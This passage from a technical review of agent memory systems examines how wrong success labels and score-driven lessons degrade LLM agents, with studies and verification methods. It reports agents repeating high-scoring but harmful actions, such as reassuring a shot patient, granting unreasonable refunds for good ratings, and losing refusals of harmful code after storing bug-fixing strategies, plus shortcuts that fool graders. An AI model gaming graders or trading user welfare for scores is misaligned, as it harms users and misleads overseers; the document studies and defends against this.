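Deleting a bad entry may also fail to remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can return after deletion. An agent follows the rule on a new task, and the memory system stores that run. If the rule is then deleted, an LLM drawing lessons from the stored run can arrive at the same rule again.

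If an operator deleted the haversine lesson but kept the successful runs that had used this map shortcut, an LLM reading those runs could easily recommend the formula again.

Wang and colleagues compared storing such rules with discarding them after one task. Both versions kept the record of past runs and could draw rules from it for a new task. Discarding the rules gave better results in all four comparisons.

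| Model | Tasks | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Household | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

These results show that stored rules can hurt. A correct rule can also do harm when an agent applies it to the wrong task. The results do not show that deleted rules return through later runs. The evidence for that is weaker and consists of associations between the rules an agent had seen and the rules an LLM later drew from its runs.

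### Shortcuts kept because they scored well

A success label can also encourage behaviour that earns a good score but works against the user or the company. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request.

In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the interests of the user or the company. None of the models did this without the histories. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent only reassured them and suggested they breathe deeply.

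The 60% figure doesn't show how often this problem would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the histories to test for it. The comparison with no memory is more informative, because it shows that the models could all handle the requests properly and that the stored successes caused the errors.

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to associate refunds with good ratings. The timing is uncertain because there were only ten test requests, but the case suggests that a single highly rated mistake can be enough to make an agent's later behaviour worse.

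A change to the prompt provides some evidence for the trust route. When the researchers told agents that the memories were "for reference only" and that they should decide independently, the average rate of harmful choices across the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The agents saw the same memories, so the rate must have fallen because they followed those memories less closely.

### Labels that check only the result

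Even a correct success label may be silent about how the agent achieved the result. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, point out that many memory systems use this rule:

$$\text{store the strategy if } r_{\text{task}} > \delta$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the score for the task and $\delta$ is the pass mark. The rule sets a minimum task score but no minimum for safety, privacy or honesty.

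To test the effect, the researchers gave agents harmless tasks in science, mathematics, tool use and coding, with accurate feedback on whether each answer was right. They then froze the agents' memory and tested them on separate questions about topics such as safety, privacy and truthfulness.

The tests covered three existing memory systems, including ReasoningBank and Memento, each with two models and in four subjects, for a total of 24 comparisons. The trustworthiness score was lower after the last task than before the first in 18 comparisons and higher in 6. In mathematics, all six scores fell, by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The largest drop was for ReasoningBank with GPT-5.2 on tool use, from 75.8% to 58.1%.

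Scores can therefore fall even when the right-or-wrong feedback is accurate. But these overall scores don't show which entries caused the drop, and irrelevant memories may have distracted the agents. Many of the changes were also small.

Shao and colleagues found a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Without memory, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. It refused only 54.4% when its prompt included strategies it had collected over three rounds of ordinary bug fixing on SWE-bench Verified. Tests that check whether a bug is fixed can't detect this drop in refusals.

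TAME, the system that Cheng and colleagues propose, attaches a written warning about possible risks to each entry. It also updates each entry's score after later tasks:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + 0.2\,c\,(r - Q)$$

The result $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An LLM estimates the entry's contribution, $c$, from 0 to 1. A new entry's score starts at 0.5, and ten successes in a row with full credit would raise it to about 0.95. TAME retrieves the highest-scoring entries among those for similar tasks.

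This promotes entries that help, but it also promotes any shortcut that the grader keeps accepting, as Memento's learned retrieval does. The written warnings are meant to limit the damage. TAME's own trustworthiness score still fell in six of eight comparisons, by at most 3.4 points.

### Evidence that imperfect memories can still help

A memory with wrong labels can still be better than no memory. On BIRD, the agent with self-graded memory averaged 54.0% correct over two task orders, compared with 52.4% for the agent without memory, even though about two in five of its trusted entries were wrong. A faulty query may still contain useful information, such as which tables a database has.

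ReasoningBank reported a larger benefit. On 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, its system raised the success rate from 46.7% to 53.9%, using labels the model gave its own runs. Asadolahi and colleagues accept such results and argue that self-graded memory helps when answers that look right usually are right, and becomes risky when they aren't.

Ye and colleagues then tested how well the gains hold up with a stronger agent, based on GPT-5-mini, which scored 55.3% on the same 684 tasks without memory. They also ran each experiment three times and tried shuffled task orders, because WebArena's default order tends to put easier tasks first. The table gives average success rates on the full benchmarks, including VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that also requires agents to understand images.

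| Model and benchmark | No memory | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, WebArena | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% and 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, WebArena | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% and 56.4% |

In the default order, GPT-5-mini gained 1.5 points on WebArena, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$). After three more runs, the evidence was slightly stronger but still inconclusive ($p = 0.07$). In the shuffled orders, the agent did about 4.5 points worse than with no memory. Shuffling didn't hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, so task order doesn't always have this effect.

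Ye and colleagues used the benchmark's own scores, so wrong verdicts from an LLM judge can't explain these losses. Some of those scores are wrong, as the "$0.00" case shows, but the memory system also produced poor lessons from correctly labelled runs. For example, it often recommended using a website's programming interface, although the agent could only work through the browser.

Ye and colleagues therefore gave the LLM that writes the lessons more information, including the grading criteria, error messages from the website and a description of what the agent could do. This raised success by 2.9 and 1.1 points in the two shuffled orders on WebArena, but the agent still did worse than with no memory.

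## Checking stored successes with a second signal

One way to catch wrong success labels is to store a run only if a second signal also accepts it. How much this helps depends on whether the two signals make their mistakes on the same runs.

Suppose the first signal has a leniency of 0.3 and the second 0.2. If their errors are independent, both accept a failed run with probability 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If every failed run that fools the second signal also fools the first, both accept 20%, and the first signal adds nothing. In between, the result depends on the correlation $\varphi$ between their verdicts on failed runs:

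$$P(\text{both accept}) = l_1 l_2 + \varphi\sqrt{l_1(1-l_1)\,l_2(1-l_2)}$$

A correlation of 0.4 gives about 13%. The table applies the two extremes to 100 runs, 20 of which succeeded. Both signals have a sensitivity of 0.9, and their errors on successful runs are independent.

| Stored if accepted by | Good runs stored | Failed runs stored | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 18 | 24 | 43% |
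| Both, independent errors on failed runs | 16 | 5 | 77% |
| Both, same errors on failed runs | 16 | 16 | 50% |

The second signal must correlate with actual success, and its errors must be independent of the first signal's. A coin toss has errors independent of any grader's, but using it to filter runs would discard half of the good runs and half of the bad ones, leaving precision unchanged.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

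Adding more language models is a poor way to get independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the effective number of independent judges:

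$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer had a larger effect, but also that more accurate models make more similar errors, so a stronger second judge may be less independent.

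The sentence pairs are very different from agent runs, and people often disagreed about them too. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

### A second opinion on 300 stored answers

Asadolahi and colleagues tested second checks on an agent's memory, using the 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded itself. For each check, they measured how well its scores tracked the truth and how strongly its errors correlated with the self-grades' errors. They then lowered the stored scores of the answers it flagged. Before this correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

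| Second check | Correlation with truth | Correlation with self-grading errors | Stored scores' correlation with truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku answers again, to see if the answer changes | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as a critical judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
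| Comparison with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The larger GPT models judged more accurately than the smallest one, but they also repeated more of Haiku's errors. Averaging their verdicts didn't solve this, because the two strongest judges' errors had a correlation of 0.69. When all three GPT models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time, partly because the questions were hard.

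The evidence check worked far better. It removed the success label from 123 of Haiku's 144 supposed successes but kept it on all 15 that were correct, so precision rose from 10% to 71%. Removing 123 labels at random would have taken the label from about 13 of those 15. But this is close to a best case, because a document about a factual question may contain the answer. There is usually no such document for a task like rebooking a flight.

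A short calculation shows why a check can't correct errors that it repeats. Let $b$ be the error in a stored score. The second check's error is $\beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the first error that it repeats and $\eta$ is unrelated noise. Moving the stored score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the second score leaves an error of:

$$b' = \big(1 - \alpha(1-\beta)\big)\,b + \alpha\eta$$

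If $\beta = 1$, the original error remains in full and the correction only adds noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the original error, the correction with the best choice of $\alpha$ removes 80% of the variance when $\beta = 0$, 50% when $\beta = 0.5$ and 14% when $\beta = 0.8$.

### Why lowering every score doesn't help

Self-grades are too generous, but a formula that rescales them using only the score cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one if both scored 0.9. If the formula also keeps higher scores above lower ones, a system that retrieves the top-ranked entries will retrieve the same ones as before.

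Asadolahi and colleagues confirmed this on a separate set of 50 answers. The self-grades had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance, and ordinary rescaling did not change it. A formula fitted to the true answers reached 0.59, the same as reversing the order of the scores would give. A system needs new evidence about each entry to separate two that have the same score.

### When to demote a stored success

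Demoting an entry means lowering its score or replacing its success label with a failure label. Let $g$ be the average gain from demoting a bad run, $h$ the average loss from demoting a good one, and $\rho$ the share of flagged runs that are truly bad. Demotion helps on average if:

$$\rho g - (1-\rho)h > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

For example, suppose each bad run left in memory would cause two later failures, and each good run demoted would cause one. Demoting all the flagged runs then reduces failures only if more than a third of them are bad. If a check flags 100 runs and 60 are bad, demoting them all prevents 120 failures and causes 40. But if the good runs are the only examples of an unusual task, demoting one might cause six failures. The threshold then rises to 75%, and demoting the same 100 runs would prevent 120 failures but cause 240.

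Bad runs that the check misses don't affect the threshold and simply stay in memory, where they already were. Even a check that misses most bad runs can therefore help if its flags are usually right.

### Three checks that need no reference answer

Asadolahi and colleagues built a demotion method called LUCID and tested it on BIRD, the benchmark of database questions. LUCID flags a stored query for any of three reasons:

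- **It doesn't run reliably:** the query stops with an error, takes too long or gives different results when run twice.
- **It returns nothing useful:** the result is empty or contains only missing values, although the question expects an answer.
- **It contains an unexplained name:** the query filters on a name or similar text that isn't in the question. A question about schools in Fresno, for example, might produce a query for schools in Oakland, copied from an earlier entry.

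None of these checks needs the correct answer or another call to a language model. LUCID relabels a flagged query from success to failure but keeps it, so the agent can still use it as an example of what went wrong. LUCID flagged 649 entries across three memory banks. Of these, 90% were wrong, compared with about 46% of all entries.

| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
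| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The average gain of 2.9 points is about 44 more correct answers out of 1,534. The two memory agents used the same model, prompts and task order, and differed only in the stored labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the previous section's loop model that wrong labels cause errors. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gain was twice as large in one task order as in the other. The BIRD experiment also had no version that demoted the same number of entries at random.

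The 90% figure wouldn't hold for a memory with fewer wrong entries. If LUCID flagged good and bad entries at the same rates as on BIRD, about 54% of its flags would be correct if 10% of the entries were wrong, and about 36% if 5% were wrong. In the 5% case, demotion would do more harm than good if $g$ and $h$ were equal.

Similar checks exist for other agents. A program can test whether code compiles, whether a cited source supports a claim, or whether repeating a tool call has an unwanted second effect. Stronger unit tests, a behaviour monitor or a reviewer told to look for bugs can also serve as the second signal, but their errors must still differ from the first signal's.

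### Model reviewers with evidence to check

Language models can work better as second checks when they have evidence to compare. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two different models each attempt every task twice. A third model compared the four runs and proposed lessons. The first two models then separately checked each lesson against the runs, the task's rules and the feedback from the environment. The system stored a lesson only if both models approved it.

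| Lessons stored if approved by | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 88–90% | 32–40% | 90.0–91.7% |
| Both reviewers | 82% | 12% | 96.5% |

If the reviewers' errors were independent, both would accept about 13% of the wrong lessons (0.32 × 0.40). The measured rate was 12%, so these reviewers shared far fewer errors than the judges in the earlier tests, possibly because each had four runs to check the lesson against. But the percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 25 wrong lessons, so the close match could be luck.

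*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also gives its reviewer evidence from the run, such as error messages and the results of tests that the agent can see. It is designed to keep the reviewer's verdict attached to each memory. An entry becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and the reviewer's confidence is at least 0.60. Otherwise, the system can reject it, keep it as provisional or turn it into a warning. The verdict also affects how often the system retrieves an active entry and which entry it keeps when two conflict.

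The reviewer accepted 9.3% of failed runs, according to a comparison of nearly 52,000 verdicts with the benchmarks' own results. Of 60 such mistakes that were traced, the later steps kept 38 out of active memory. MemGuard also outperformed, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, a version that used the verdict only when deciding what to store. On WebArena, its lead ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points. Some of that lead may come from other features, such as merging duplicates and archiving old entries.

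Wang and colleagues also changed 30% of the verdicts at random and found that MemGuard lost less performance than the one-time filter. Wang and colleagues say this test offers no guarantee against systematic errors. Random errors are easier to outvote than an exploit that leads the reviewer to the wrong verdict every time.

### Keeping the run behind each lesson

According to one rule in an ExpeL memory, a household task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp. The run the rule came from contradicted it, but an agent that saw only the rule followed it and failed a task it could solve without memory.

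*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to a summary of its source run and to the full record. WikiTrace prompts the agent to open the full record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or if an action fails. The table gives averages over eight sets of tasks. "Newly failed" is the share of tasks that the agent usually solved without memory but failed in these runs.

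| Set-up | Average score | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% when rerun |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their runs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The links improved the average score on all eight sets and raised the cost per task by 17%. Opening a source run changed the agent's plan 43% of the time, most often by correcting a lesson.

Access to the runs may not explain the whole gain. Agents with links also did better in runs where they didn't open any, and they reported using fewer lessons. The prompt's advice to check lessons may have made them more selective.

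Lee and colleagues also took the success labels from the benchmarks, so they tested wrong lessons more than wrong labels. A link to the stored run can still help with a wrong label if the exploit is visible in the run. For instance, an agent that opened the run behind the map shortcut could see that the driving time was only an estimate. But a link doesn't verify anything by itself, and an agent that believed the original false claim might believe it again.

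### Counting how often a lesson helps

SelfSuite, the system in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, also judges stored lessons by later results. It counts how often each lesson preceded a success or a failure. Lessons that keep preceding failures lose weight, and the system may delete them.

SelfSuite has no access to the benchmark's scores, so it must judge each later task itself. Before work begins, the agent's model designs up to three judges, which then stay fixed. The judges read the resulting database or files as well as the transcript. If they reject an attempt, the agent tries once more with feedback.

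SelfSuite succeeded on 89.5% of tasks, compared with 81.7% for the same agent without it. Most of the benefit seems to come from the second attempt, since removing it lowered the success rate in all five repeats, by 7.8 points on average. Removing memory lowered the rate by 6.4 points on average, but the rate fell in three repeats and rose in two. The study didn't test the counts separately, so it offers little evidence that they work.

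The counts also depend on the judges. After adjustments based on ten tasks with known results, the judges still accepted 13% to 53% of failed attempts, depending on the type of task, and so credited the lessons behind those attempts.

The same study gave the true result of every task to versions of ACE, a method that maintains a written playbook for the agent. They scored 80.4%, compared with 81.6% and 83.6% when the same versions used self-graded results. The differences are small enough that they could be noise, but they fit Ye and colleagues' finding that a system can draw poor lessons from correctly labelled runs.

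### What stricter storage costs

Every additional check discards some real successes. Requiring two independent signals, each with a sensitivity of 0.9, keeps 81% of them. Before their adjustment, SelfSuite's judges approved 6% of runs on the airline tasks, although 66% had succeeded. A memory bank that stored only approved runs would have kept at most one in eleven of the successes.

Splitting one verdict into many narrow questions can have the same effect. If a judge correctly confirms each of five requirements 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will approve only 77% of good runs. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) uses the term "accumulated verification noise" for good memories that a system loses because more checks have to come out correct.

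The second check also discards more real successes on some kinds of task than on others. Suppose an agent has 50 real successes on database updates and 50 on research questions, and the check confirms 90% of the database runs but 30% of the research runs. The memory will then hold 45 database runs and 15 research runs. The agent ends up with the fewest examples of the tasks that are hardest to check, and these may also be the tasks where it most needs help.

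A system can reduce these losses by storing unconfirmed runs without treating them as successes. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory that does this for records from outside tools. If the tool can't prove that a record is genuine, people can still view it, but the system doesn't learn from it. A later check could restore a good run that the first check missed.

Exploits that satisfy both signals are harder to filter out. In the earlier example of 100 hard runs, 5 took a shortcut that the grader always accepted, and these made up 13% of the stored successes. Suppose a second grader has the same error rates, errs independently of the first on honest runs, and also accepts every shortcut. The memory then keeps about 15 real successes, 3 ordinary failures and all 5 shortcuts. Precision on the honest runs improves greatly, but the shortcuts' share of stored successes rises from 13%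 to 21%.

Two checks of the final result are especially likely to have the same weakness. For example, both accept a published fix that the agent copied. Pairing one of them with a check of the run itself is safer, if the memory system kept a complete record of the run.
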